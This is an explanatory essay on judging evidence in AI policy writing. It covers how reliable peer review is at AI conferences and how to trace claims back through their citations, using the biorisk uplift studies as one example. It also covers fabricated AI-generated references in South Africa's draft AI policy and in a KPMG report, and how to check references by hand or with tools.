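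But differences in expertise can't explain all the disagreement. The two NeurIPS committees for each paper came from a random split, so neither should have been systematically more expert. In 24 cases, everyone on one committee wanted to accept the paper and everyone on the other wanted to reject it. Hesselberg and colleagues compare reviewers to a thermometer, which can't be trusted if two readings taken moments apart differ by 3°C, however good the reason for the variation.

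Reviewers' differing expertise is a better reason to trust their comments than their verdicts. If one reviewer finds a legal problem and another finds a technical one, an editor who reads both reports learns about both, but a reader who knows only that the journal accepted the paper doesn't learn what the problems were or whether the author fixed them.

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. Since reviewers will make mistakes anyway, it may be better if they make different ones, so that no type of paper is shut out everywhere. An unconventional proposal for regulating AI, for example, might find a sympathetic reviewer at the second or third journal. This variation is good for the field, but it makes any single acceptance less informative.

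Peer review can improve a paper even if the decision to accept or reject it is close to random. In medicine, most of the changes that reviewers request make the reporting of methods clearer, but they request fairly few, and many reports of clinical trials still omit basic details. The comparisons of preprints with their journal versions also found that the main message rarely changed. Overall, the evidence supports a modest benefit, mostly clearer reporting of methods.

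Expecting review may improve a paper more than the review itself does. Authors who expect a hostile expert to read their work have a reason to check their calculations and tone down their claims before submitting. Planted-error trials can't detect this benefit, because they add mistakes to papers that are already finished. The benefit is plausible but hard to measure, since researchers would have to compare work the same authors wrote with and without expecting review.

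The prospect of rejection is also a weaker deterrent than it looks, because authors can take a rejected paper elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence found that at least 427 of the 1,264 papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other venues. Authors also tend to overestimate their chances. At NeurIPS in 2021, they typically put their chance of acceptance at about 70%, when the acceptance rate was about 26%.

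### Overloaded reviewers and AI-written reviews

Reviewers at AI conferences now have far more to read. By early November 2026, reviewers for ICLR 2027 had written 125,048 reviews. Arbuzov and colleagues calculate that this took 188 working years, at three hours per review. Papers had an average of 3.09 reviews, down from 3.9 the year before. Returning to 3.9 would take about 50 more working years and would raise the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% only from 58.5% to 60.8%.

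Conferences have started to limit how many papers each author can submit. ICLR set the limit at 20 for 2027. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for language technology conferences, introduced the same limit in October 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). A limit of 20 restrains only the most prolific authors.

Disagreement among ICLR reviewers of the same paper changed little between 2023 and 2025, so the scores don't show that tired reviewers have become careless. But reviewers gave fewer high scores, either because outstanding papers had become a smaller share of submissions or because reviewers had grown more reluctant to praise them. As a result, more papers scored near the cutoff, where a small difference of opinion decides the outcome.

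Some reviewers use AI models to write their reviews. Huang cites a 2024 study by Liang and colleagues, which estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The share has probably risen since, because the models are much better and reviewers have more work. NeurIPS ran an experiment in 2026 on how reviewers use language models and how this affects their reviews.

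An AI-written review isn't necessarily bad, and using a model only to correct a reviewer's English doesn't weaken the review. The greater danger is that several reviewers use the same model. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of AI models agreed with each other more than the human committees at NeurIPS did. If three reviewers paste a paper into the same chatbot, their reports may agree because the same model wrote them, and an editor can't easily tell. Researchers who find rising agreement among reviewers in future studies will need to rule this out before treating it as an improvement.

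### Papers on law and policy

Very little of this research covers legal scholarship or policy analysis. Only three of the 44 reliability figures that Bornmann and colleagues compared across disciplines came from economics or law. They found no difference between disciplines, but three figures are too few to show that reviewers in law agree as much as reviewers in medicine.

Studies of grant review provide slightly more evidence. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports that the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences and 0.19 in the sciences. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, studied 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund and found that reviewers agreed more about humanities proposals than about bioscience proposals. So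 there is no good reason to think that reviewers agree less outside the sciences, although grant reviewers judge plans for research rather than finished arguments.

The closest evidence on value judgements suggests that reviewers agree on them less than on whether to accept a paper. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees agreed on about 96% of all the papers because hardly any had a flag. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.11, compared with 0.34 for decisions to accept or reject. Reviewers disagreed partly because they weren't sure what to flag, and they have even less guidance when judging whether a proposed AI rule is fair or proportionate.

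The planted-error trials all used medical papers with flawed methods. The results should apply fairly well to an AI governance paper that reports a survey or an experiment, because its reviewers look for the same kinds of flaw. They are much weaker evidence of whether a law professor would notice an overruled case or a misread statutory definition. Those errors might be easier to catch, since the reviewer can look up the text. Researchers could test this by planting a few in a legal manuscript, much as the BMJ did with papers on clinical trials.

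The finding about famous names probably does carry over to AI governance. Reputation can sway reviewers more easily when there is no calculation to check, and the field is small, so many people in it know each other.

The label can also cover different review procedures at the same venue. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) lists three tracks in the main conference, each with its own committee and criteria. One track is for position papers, so an essay on AI regulation accepted there has passed peer review, but not against the standards for a technical result.

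For an important claim, it is best to read the reviews if they are public. NeurIPS has published the reviews of accepted papers on the website OpenReview, where a reader can see whether anyone questioned the claim and how the authors answered. If nobody mentioned the claim, the paper's acceptance adds almost nothing to the case for believing it, because the reviewers may not have checked it. The 2021 NeurIPS form asked reviewers to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and even a 3, "fairly confident", meant that they hadn't carefully checked the mathematics or other details.

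## Tracing a claim back through its citations

Most papers have no public reviews, so a reader who needs to rely on a claim usually has to check it alone. The most direct way is to follow the citation back to the original data or argument and see whether it supports what the later author wrote. This works equally well for law review articles, preprints, think tank reports and journal papers.

### How to trace a claim

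1. Copy out the exact sentence, with any number, date or group of people it mentions.
2. Open the source in the footnote. If its authors took the claim from somewhere else, open that source too, and continue until you reach the people who did the work.
3. Read the methods as well as the abstract. For a percentage, find out what it is a percentage of. For an experiment, look for the comparison group. For a legal claim, read the statute or the ruling.
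4. Put the original finding next to the later sentence and compare who it covers, what it measured, when, and how certain its authors were.

If the reference is fabricated, the rest of the document needs a much closer check. More often, the source exists but supports a slightly different claim.

Authors commonly cite a claim secondhand, from a source that only repeats it. Suh and colleagues, for example, took their estimate of how long peer review lasts from a 2013 study. Someone who cites Suh and colleagues for that estimate in 2026 makes an old number look recent, and probably hasn't checked which fields the original study covered.

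Authors also drop caveats from the work they cite. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues sorted the harms discussed in 167 papers on large general-purpose AI models into 14 categories. They warned that many of the papers were preprints, some of them heavily cited, and said they were using the literature only to show the range of concerns people had raised. If someone writing a policy report cited this work for the claim that "researchers have identified 14 harms of AI," the paper and the number would be real, but readers would think somebody had confirmed the harms.

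A claim with many citations can rest on little evidence. If four reports cite the same experiment, a fifth report that cites all four still relies on only one experiment. Counting the separate datasets is more useful than counting the references, and it often takes only a few minutes with the reference lists open side by side.

Self-citation can make a claim look more widely supported than it is. The practice is often legitimate, because specialists in a small field may have done most of the relevant work themselves. But if an institute supports a claim with its own earlier report, and that report cites an even earlier one, a reader may go through three documents without finding support from anyone outside the institute.

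### What people cite to US agencies

Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 public comments that show how common some of these habits are. The comments come from 40 dockets, the public files that ten federal agencies opened on proposed rules or requests for information. The dockets held 13,698 comments, but Tran and colleagues left out short ones, unreadable files, extra attachments and near-identical letters from mass campaigns.

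One study used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find each citation and the sentence it supported. Human annotators marked up 101 documents to check the model's output. The model missed some citations, and 18% to 20% of what it returned didn't match anything the annotators had marked. Some of those mismatches may be citations that the model copied incorrectly.

Simple rules then sorted most of the citations by type. For example, one rule treated a web address ending in .gov as a government source. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5, searched the web for the 2,714 citations that the rules couldn't place. Tran and colleagues kept its 1,355 high-confidence classifications, checked 623 of them by hand, and found three mistakes.

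Of the 26,540 citations classified, 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government documents and 6% to legal sources. Businesses relied especially on websites, and universities cited far more research than businesses did in comments of the same length. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited more law and government documents than their members did.

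In the analysis of publication status, 1,867 of the 4,451 research citations (41.9%) went to preprints. Tran and colleagues counted a paper as a preprint if it had no peer-reviewed version on the day the comment was submitted, so the figure reflects the papers' status when the agency received them. They checked 180 papers by hand and had classified 169 correctly, so the percentage could be off by a few points. The appendix lists 5,364 citations to research articles, about 900 more than the analysis covers, and the missing ones may have been harder to identify.

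The share of preprints ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society groups, but the differences were not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for comment length and repeat commenters. The 1,867 citations were to 921 different preprints, of which 401 (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. That percentage should rise, because some of the preprints were recent.

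Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited their own organisation's work at least once. Just 38 of them made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (54.8%), an average of 55 each. These were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. Businesses didn't stand out, although Tran and colleagues had expected them to because an earlier study of food industry submissions had found that pattern.

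An official who reads every comment on a proposal may therefore see the same organisation's reports repeatedly and mistake this for wide support. The 38 organisations are not necessarily doing anything wrong, since a group that comments on many AI proposals will naturally cite its main report each time.

Tran and colleagues didn't examine how commenters used their sources, so the study doesn't show how many of the 26,540 citations support the sentences they are attached to. Two citations in their own paper are worth tracing.

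### A publication rate from the wrong paper

Tran and colleagues compare their 43.5% with a publication rate of "up to 66%" for computer science preprints, which they credit to Sutton and Gong (2017). But Sutton and Gong took papers accepted by 63 leading computer science conferences and measured the share that were also on arXiv, which was 23% for 2017. They didn't measure how many preprints get published. The closest number to 66% in their paper is 65%, the share of papers at one machine learning conference that were on arXiv.

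The 66% probably comes from *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which searched for published versions of 141,961 computer science papers posted on arXiv from 2008 to 2017. It found that 66% had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue under the same title and another 11% under a different one, for a total of 77%.

Even with the right source, the 43.5% and 66% figures are hard to compare because the two studies define "preprint" differently. Lin and colleagues include papers posted on arXiv after publication. Many papers fit that description, as Sutton and Gong found that 44% of the 2017 conference papers on arXiv were posted only after the conference accepted them. Tran and colleagues counted only work that was still unpublished when someone cited it. They attribute the gap between the figures to recent preprints needing more time, which is likely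 part of the reason, along with the different definitions.

The mistake does little harm to the paper, because none of its main findings depends on the 66%. It could still spread if someone writing about preprints copies the sentence and its reference.

### Two percentages that can't be compared

The other citation matters more because Tran and colleagues use it to support their main result on preprints. They write that their 41.9% figure "tracks nearly identically" with an earlier finding that preprint citation in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024.

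The claim's cited source is a 2025 preprint by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne. It is easy to confuse with another 2025 paper, by Suh, Jihyuk Bang and Jiwoo Han, which covers nearly the same regions and the same decade. The Suh and Byrne title mentions preprints and citation trends but not policy documents. Its figures are also very close to the European ones in the other paper, which are 4.8% for 2015 and 38.4% for 2024, so the two sets of figures probably measure the same kind of thing.

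Suh and colleagues took academic publications on "AI" and "policy" from the database Web of Science and measured the share that cited at least one arXiv preprint. They state that they did not focus on official policy documents or government publications. If Suh and Byrne used the same method, "AI policy documents" is the wrong description and could lead a reader to believe that 40% of government papers on AI cite preprints.

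The percentages also have different denominators, since Suh and colleagues divide by the number of papers and Tran and colleagues by the number of references. If 100 papers have 50 references each, and 40 of the papers cite one preprint each, the first method gives 40% and the second gives 0.8% (40 of 5,000 references). If those 40 papers cited only preprints, both methods would give 40%. A figure of 40% from the first method is therefore compatible with almost any lower figure from the second, and the close match is a coincidence.

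The two studies also differ in how they treat preprints that later came out in a journal. Suh and colleagues searched the reference lists for "arXiv", which would include these papers. Tran and colleagues checked publication dates and counted them as peer-reviewed.

*Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) offers a fairer comparison for Suh and colleagues' figures, because it also reports the share of articles that cite at least one preprint. Among long-established journals, that share peaked at nearly one in five in 2021. In the same year, it was 43.6% for the US publications on AI and policy and 31.3% for the European ones. The samples cover different preprint servers, so the exact gap is uncertain, but academics who write about AI policy seem to cite preprints unusually often.

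The table shows what each of these figures measures.

| Figure | A percentage of what? | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|
| 41.9% | Research citations in US public comments on AI | Cited work with no peer-reviewed version on the day of the comment |
| 43.5% | Different preprints cited in those comments | Preprints that later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue |
| 37.8% (US, 2024) | Academic publications containing "AI" and "policy" | Publications citing at least one arXiv preprint |
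| Nearly 20% (2021) | Articles in long-established journals | Articles citing at least one preprint |
| 66% | Computer science papers posted on arXiv, 2008–2017 | Papers published under the same title, before or after posting |
| 23% (2017) | Papers accepted by leading computer science conferences | Papers that are also on arXiv |

Tran and colleagues already have the data to count how many comments cite at least one arXiv preprint, which would let them compare their results with those of Suh and colleagues.

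### Checking a paper against itself

Readers can catch some errors without opening another source, because a paper often reports the same result in the abstract, the text, a chart and an appendix. If the numbers differ, at least one is wrong.

In the text of their November 2026 preprint, Tran and colleagues report that universities cited research articles at 7.84 times the rate of businesses, but their chart of the same result shows 8.16. The appendix lists their model's coefficients on a logarithmic scale, 0.348 for universities in general and a further 1.711 for universities citing research. These add up to 2.059, and e raised to the power 2.059 is 7.84, so the figure in the text matches the appendix.

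The chart also has 3.41 for government commenters citing government documents, where the text has 3.33, and 3.39 for civil society groups citing research, where the text has 3.47. The appendix again supports the text in both cases. Most likely, the chart comes from a different run of the model and nobody updated it. The differences are too small to affect any conclusion, but anyone quoting the result should use 7.84. The appendix also lists 26 dockets in this model, while the paper describes 40. Perhaps the other 14 had no comments left after the exclusions.

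A number can also change meaning between a paper's results and its discussion. In their results, Tran and colleagues report that 43.5% of the distinct preprints were later published. In the discussion, they apply the same percentage to citations, but the percentage for citations could be different if people cited some preprints much more than others.

A more serious mistake in the discussion is the claim that business commenters "most often refer to their own research". In the results, 40.3% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses. Businesses ranked first on a narrower measure, the share of citations to their own research that went to preprints (64.1%). Someone who read only the discussion could easily report that industry cites itself more than anyone else does, which the results contradict.

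Suh and colleagues mistakenly report a fall as a rise. They write that Europe's rate of citing preprints rose to 48.1% in 2024, and they take this as a sign of "a consistent embrace" of preprints. Their table lists 633 of 1,647 publications for that year, which is 38.4%, down from 40.9% in 2023. The rates in the United States and South Korea also fell that year.

It is worth checking the newest version of the preprint before citing or criticising one of these numbers. An inconsistency doesn't make the whole paper unreliable. Tran and colleagues published enough detail for a reader to find their mistakes, and a paper without an appendix might contain more of them.

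### What the other side cites

Tracing a citation can show that a study supports a sentence, but not which studies the author left out. Such omissions are a risk in policy documents, because politically opposed organisations tend to rely on different research.

*Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2024) examined 49,345 US congressional committee reports and hearings and 191,118 documents from 121 ideological think tanks. Of the scientific papers that committees cited, only 5.5% were cited by both Democratic-controlled and Republican-controlled committees. Of those that think tanks cited, 5.2% were cited by both left-leaning and right-leaning organisations.

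The overlap is this small partly because a paper that only one document cites can't have citations from both sides. To account for this, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, kept only papers with at least two policy citations and combined committees with think tanks. Both sides had cited 6.7% of these papers. Randomly shuffling the political labels produced an overlap of 14.1%, so the real overlap is about half of what it would be if politics made no difference.

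Tran and colleagues cite the published version of the earlier study for the 5% figure. They report the figure accurately but omit the comparison with chance, so a reader will probably overestimate the divide.

Timing may also slightly exaggerate the partisan gap in congressional citations. The researchers label a committee by the party that controls its chamber, so a single committee's citations under each party come from different years, and some papers didn't exist yet when one party was last in control. But different parties controlled the House and the Senate for several of the years covered, so committees of both parties were often citing research at the same time. Timing also can't explain the result for think tanks, which publish continuously and show almost the same overlap.

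The divide was wider for computer science, where the overlap was 20% to 25% of what chance would produce. The data end in early 2021, before ChatGPT made AI a major political issue, so the figure for AI research today could be quite different. Preprints made up a few per cent of the papers in this study, compared with 41.9% of research citations in the comments on AI. Even allowing for the difference between counting papers and counting citations, AI policy seems to depend on unreviewed work far more than policy in general did.

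When a think tank report cites a dozen studies that all support the same conclusion, a reader can quickly test it by finding a report on the same question from an organisation with opposite politics. If the second report cites entirely different studies, those are evidence the first may have left out. If both cite the same study but interpret it differently, that study is the one to read in full.

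### The claim that language models help novices make biological weapons

The claim that language models could help people without training make biological weapons has been one of the most influential claims in AI governance arguments about regulation. It is a good one to trace because the evidence has changed a lot since 2023, but people often still word the claim the same way.

An early source is *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, a June 2023 preprint by Soice, Rocha and colleagues. "Dual-use" research can be used for both good and harm. In a course at MIT, students without a science background spent an hour testing whether chatbots would help non-experts cause a pandemic. The preprint reported what the chatbots offered and concluded that language models would make agents capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible, even to people with little or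 no laboratory training.

The exercise is reasonable evidence that chatbots in 2023 would discuss the subject, but it can't support the conclusion. The abstract describes no comparison group of students using only a search engine, so we can't tell how much the chatbots added. Nobody tested whether the students could have carried anything out. "Will make widely accessible" is also a prediction, and a one-hour classroom exercise is weak evidence for it.

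*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), another preprint from the same month, is more cautious. It argues that language models have features that could make them better teachers than search engines, but calls it an open question whether the models of the time were better. Anyone checking a later document that cites this paper should see whether it keeps that caveat. A policy report would be misusing the paper if it cited it as proof that chatbots already help novices more than search engines do.

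In late 2023, a writer with the username 1a3orn traced the citations in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open-source language models, and published the result on the forum LessWrong as *Propaganda or Science*. 1a3orn went through every citation on biological risk and concluded that none was good evidence for the ban and that together they created "an illusion of evidence". The best were statements by the AI developer Anthropic, based on data that outsiders couldn't see. The rest ultimately depended on a single experiment without a control group, a description that fits the MIT exercise.

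Here many citations rest on one source, and a reader of the policy paper would have had trouble noticing this without opening each reference. *Propaganda or Science* needs checking too, because its title is hostile and it covers the citations in only one policy paper, which may not be typical. One reader who replied to it agreed that the papers of the time lacked the controlled experiments needed to settle the question, but thought that 1a3orn exaggerated in places and understated the case for risk.

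The critique then changed slightly as people passed it on. On 2 November 2023, freedomandutility (2023) shared it on another forum with a short summary, under the title *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*. 1a3orn's opening summary describes "a policy paper", but freedomandutility wrote that "policy papers" were making overconfident claims. The plural may well be true, but anyone citing the critique as evidence about policy papers in general should read the original and count how many it covers.

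Freedomandutility had asked for better-designed experiments, and some now exist. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology tasks. Access to language models substantially improved their performance, often to expert level or beyond. The study is much stronger evidence than the MIT exercise because it measured what people achieved with the models. It doesn't show whether the same people could do the physical work, which takes practical skills that are hard to learn from text.

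Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with biology tasks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI help, and registered their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. This prevents researchers from choosing, after the fact, whichever analysis gives the most striking answer. Independent judges assessed the results. The models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

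The two 2026 studies can both be right, because doing well on a computer-based task is different from completing laboratory work. But people on either side of the debate can easily misquote them. "AI gives novices expert-level ability in biology" leaves out that the tasks were on a computer. "A randomised trial found that AI doesn't help novices" treats the lack of a significant difference as proof of no effect, although a trial of 153 people could miss a moderate effect. It also leaves out that Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, which are far less capable than the best models of December 2026.

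Neither study is about trained biologists. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the risk depends on who these tools help most. A document that cites research on novices to reassure or alarm readers about experts is using evidence about the wrong group.

Checking a claim's citations is separate from deciding whether governments should wait for stronger evidence before they regulate. A writer summarising the evidence today could say that novices with access to language models did much better on computer-based biology tasks, but that help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference in a randomised laboratory trial. This is longer than "studies show that AI helps novices make biological weapons", but a reader who follows the citations will find that they support it.

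## Checking references and finding errors, by hand and with AI tools

On 10 April 2026, South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for public comment. About two weeks later, News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) revealed that some of the journal articles cited in the draft were fictitious. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft on 26 April.

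### South Africa's draft AI policy

News24 found that at least six of the draft's 67 references were made up, but couldn't establish the exact number. One reference was to an article in the *AI Policy Journal*, which doesn't appear to exist. Others named real journals. The managing editor of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* said the journal had never published anyone called Burman, the supposed lead author of an article on legal frameworks for AI. Another reference gave a volume, issue and page range in the *Journal of African Law*, but that issue contains no such article.

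Several layers of government had approved the draft. *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026), a February briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, reports that it had passed a socio-economic impact assessment and that all the groups of directors-general, the civil servants who run departments, had agreed to it. Cabinet approved it on 25 March, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Everyone who approved the draft may have assumed that someone else had checked the references.

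Malatsi told a parliamentary committee in May that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference", ITWeb reports. His department relied on staff to disclose any use of AI and had no way to catch undisclosed use. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, two suspended officials admitted that ChatGPT had been used in editing the document. The department's director-general traced the references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish, but she wouldn't confirm that the fictitious ones came from it. An official who thought of ChatGPT as a proofreader may not have realised they had anything to disclose.

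The department at first called the problem "minor referencing discrepancies" that didn't affect the policy's substance. A proposal for an AI safety institute could indeed be sensible even if the bibliography contains errors, but when a reference is false, readers can't tell whether the author had any evidence for the claim. When Malatsi withdrew the draft, he said the failure had compromised its credibility.

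*SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (ITWeb, 2026) reports that a government notice dated 12 June formally retracted the draft. By then, the department had appointed seven unpaid outside experts, whose job includes assessing the evidence and references. It planned to publish a new draft in January 2027, but *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the date has slipped to March. One person could have looked up all 67 references in under six hours, at five minutes each.

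The department of home affairs had the same problem as the communications department. In the same week, it suspended two officials over AI-generated references in a Cabinet-approved white paper on citizenship and immigration (TechCentral, 2026).

### A KPMG report on AI agents

In October 2025, KPMG, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, published *Total Experience*, a report that includes examples of companies around the world using AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references, found the report through an automated search and had an expert check all 45 citations.

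GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* reports that only five of the citations accurately identified a real source. Another 28 seemed to point to a real source but got its title, author or date wrong, and 12 were too vague to trace. Of the 33 sources it could identify, GPTZero judged that 12 supported KPMG's claims, seven partly supported them and 14 did not. For example, KPMG cited a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway company as evidence that the company uses AI agents, but the press release doesn't mention AI. Another source uses "agents" to refer to people.

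Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported what KPMG wrote, compared with 11 of the 28 with wrong details. Someone who checked only whether the references were correct would have approved four claims that needed changing and might have deleted 11 that the sources fully supported.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding false references, but it published its verdict on every citation, so anyone can check its work. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* says that the Financial Times verified the errors and that UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what the report said about them. KPMG has removed the report, and a spokesperson said the firm expects its people to verify sources, according to Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI*. Before the removal, trade publications and a Czech newspaper had repeated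 some of the report's claims.

### Four checks, in order

It is best to confirm that a source exists before checking what it says, because the second check is pointless if the source doesn't exist.

1. **Does the work exist?** Search for the exact title, then open the work itself or the journal's contents page for that issue. A search result isn't enough. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a study of references in 2.5 million papers, found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that don't seem to exist but that other papers already cite. If the work can't be found, ask the journal's editor, as News24 did, or ask the author for a copy.
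2. **Are the author and date right?** *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, describes a reference with a real title and the correct conference but entirely the wrong authors. They were all prominent in the field, so a specialist skimming the list might not have noticed.
3. **Does it say what the document claims?** Find the passage and compare it with the sentence that cites it. If the footnote gives no page number, search the source for the key term or figure.
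4. **Is the passage central to the work?** A result that the authors tested deserves more weight than a remark in their introduction or a number they took from someone else. Lawyers make a similar distinction between what a court had to decide and what the judge said in passing, which doesn't bind later courts.

Law review staff do the first three as part of a cite-check, but most other documents get no such check.

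A reference can fail one of the first two checks without being fabricated. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) argues for three verdicts (real, potential and hallucinated), since some references need correcting, some need rejecting and others remain uncertain. A misspelt name or a dead link is probably human error. A real title with invented co-authors probably came from an AI model, so the rest of the list needs checking too. A working paper that nobody can find could be either, and only the author can say which.

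### How many references to check

A reader who is short of time can check a random sample. Suppose that F of a document's N references are false and the reader checks k of them. There are C(N, k) ways to choose k references out of N, and C(N − F, k) of those choices contain no false ones. The chance of finding at least one false reference is therefore:

1 − C(N − F, k) / C(N, k)

If six of 60 references are false, checking 10 gives a 68% chance of finding at least one, and checking 20 gives 92%. For the South African draft, with six false references out of 67, the chances would have been 64% and 89%, or higher if more than six were false.

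The table shows how the chance of finding a false reference depends on how many there are in a list of 60.

| False references out of 60 | Check 10 | Check 20 | Check 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 31% | 56% | 75% |
| 6 | 68% | 92% | 99% |

Checking a random sample of references works well when an author has let an AI model write much of the bibliography. In the KPMG report, checking two of the 45 citations at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one that was inaccurate or untraceable. But if a document has only one or two false references, a small sample will probably miss them. To have a 95% chance of finding a single false reference among 60, a reader has to check 57, and may as well check them all.

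These percentages apply only if the reader picks references at random and recognises a false one. An experienced reader can often do better by checking the most suspicious references first. All five of the false South African references that News24 printed have titles that fit the policy's subject almost perfectly, such as "The Impact of AI on Social Justice in South Africa", and real titles rarely fit so well. But if a reader picks references this way and finds nothing wrong, the formula can't be used to work out how reassuring that is.

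It is worth checking every reference if:

- an organisation is about to publish the document under its own name, or a government is about to rely on it;
- a sample has turned up even one fabricated reference;
- the author used AI to find, translate or format the references; or
- the list has fewer than about 30 entries, so sampling would save little time.

In other cases, checking a random sample of 20 references is a reasonable compromise. The references behind the main conclusions should still go through all four checks, because a sample could easily miss them.

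### How common fabricated references are

Two large studies from 2026 measured fabricated references in different units. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimated the share of references that are fabricated in papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. A study in The Lancet counted the biomedical papers that contain at least one fabricated reference. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two studies.

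Other researchers have audited particular conferences. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports the results of GPTZero's audit of NeurIPS papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examines three language technology conferences, including EMNLP. *Testing Our Foundations* covers SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education.

| Where | When | Fabricated references |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN | 2025 | 1.91% of references |
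| arXiv | 2025 | 0.39% of references |
| PubMed Central | 2025 | 0.27% of references |
| bioRxiv, a biology preprint server | 2025 | 0.21% of references |
| Biomedical papers (Lancet study) | 2023 | One paper in 2,828 |
| Biomedical papers (Lancet study) | 2025 | One paper in 458 |
| Biomedical papers (Lancet study) | Early 2026 | One paper in 277 |
| NeurIPS, accepted papers | 2025 | 53 of 4,841 papers (1.1%) |
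| EMNLP, main conference and Findings | 2025 | More than 100 papers |
| SIGCSE TS | 2025 | 3 references |
| SIGCSE TS | 2026 | 17 references, in seven publications |

The two large studies are hard to reconcile. The papers in the Lancet study had about 50 references each, so at PubMed Central's rate of 0.27%, there would be one fabricated reference for every seven or eight papers. The Lancet study found fabricated references in only one paper out of 458. Some papers contain several, but this can't explain such a large gap, so the studies probably have very different standards for calling a reference fabricated. The increase over time is better established than the rate itself, because the conference audits also show it. Sakai and colleagues found nearly 300 affected papers from 2024 and 2025, half of them from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference they studied.

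The Lancet study doesn't prove that AI models produced every false reference, though they are the obvious explanation. It also suggests paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and deliberate manipulation as possible causes.

The nearest figure for legal scholarship is SSRN's, which is almost five times arXiv's. It is only a rough guide, because SSRN also hosts papers in economics and other social sciences. Published law review articles should do better than SSRN drafts, since student editors look up each source, but there doesn't seem to be a comparable count for them.

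Preprint moderation removes some of the worst cases. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in manuscripts that arXiv rejected were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in those it accepted. arXiv's moderators don't audit reference lists, so they were probably rejecting these manuscripts for other faults. Journals seem to catch few of the fabricated references that reach them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* compared bioRxiv preprints with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

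A low average rate can mislead because fabricated references cluster. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) checked 50 survey papers about AI and judged 13 references to be fabricated. Seven were in one paper, four in another and one in each of two more, and the other 46 had none. The two worst papers also had many other errors in their references. Finding one fabricated reference is therefore a good reason to suspect the rest of the list.

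### AI tools that check references

Chatbots are unreliable at checking whether a reference is real when they answer from memory, because they may accept the same plausible-looking references that models invent. Better tools look up each reference in a database of publications and compare the details, as *Hallucination Detector* (2026) explains. *CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to compare the details and label the result as an exact match, a minor mismatch or a major mismatch.

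These tools produce many false alarms. GPTZero says its tool catches 99 of every 100 flawed citations but has a higher false-positive rate because it flags anything it can't verify online. ICLR ran an automated checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, but it also reported a significant false-positive rate, according to *HALLMARK*. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a manual check of 464 suspicious references confirmed only 30 as fabricated, though the researchers were deliberately conservative.

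Even a fairly accurate tool will raise mostly false alarms when fabrications are rare. Suppose a tool catches 99% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. At arXiv's rate, 1,000 references would include about four fabricated ones, and the tool would flag those along with about 50 real ones. About 7% of its warnings would be correct, compared with about 28% at SSRN's rate. A warning alone is therefore not enough evidence to accuse an author.

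False alarms are likely to be worse for policy documents. Academic databases cover journals and conferences well, but more than half of the citations in Tran and colleagues' sample of public comments on AI were to websites. If the page for a real government consultation from 2019 has moved, a citation to it will look much like an invented one.

A tool can also miss fabricated references because it failed to extract them. An earlier version of the audit in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Those 16 included three of the four papers with fabricated references, which contained nine of the 13 fabrications. Before trusting a clean result, a user should compare the number of references the tool processed with the number in the document.

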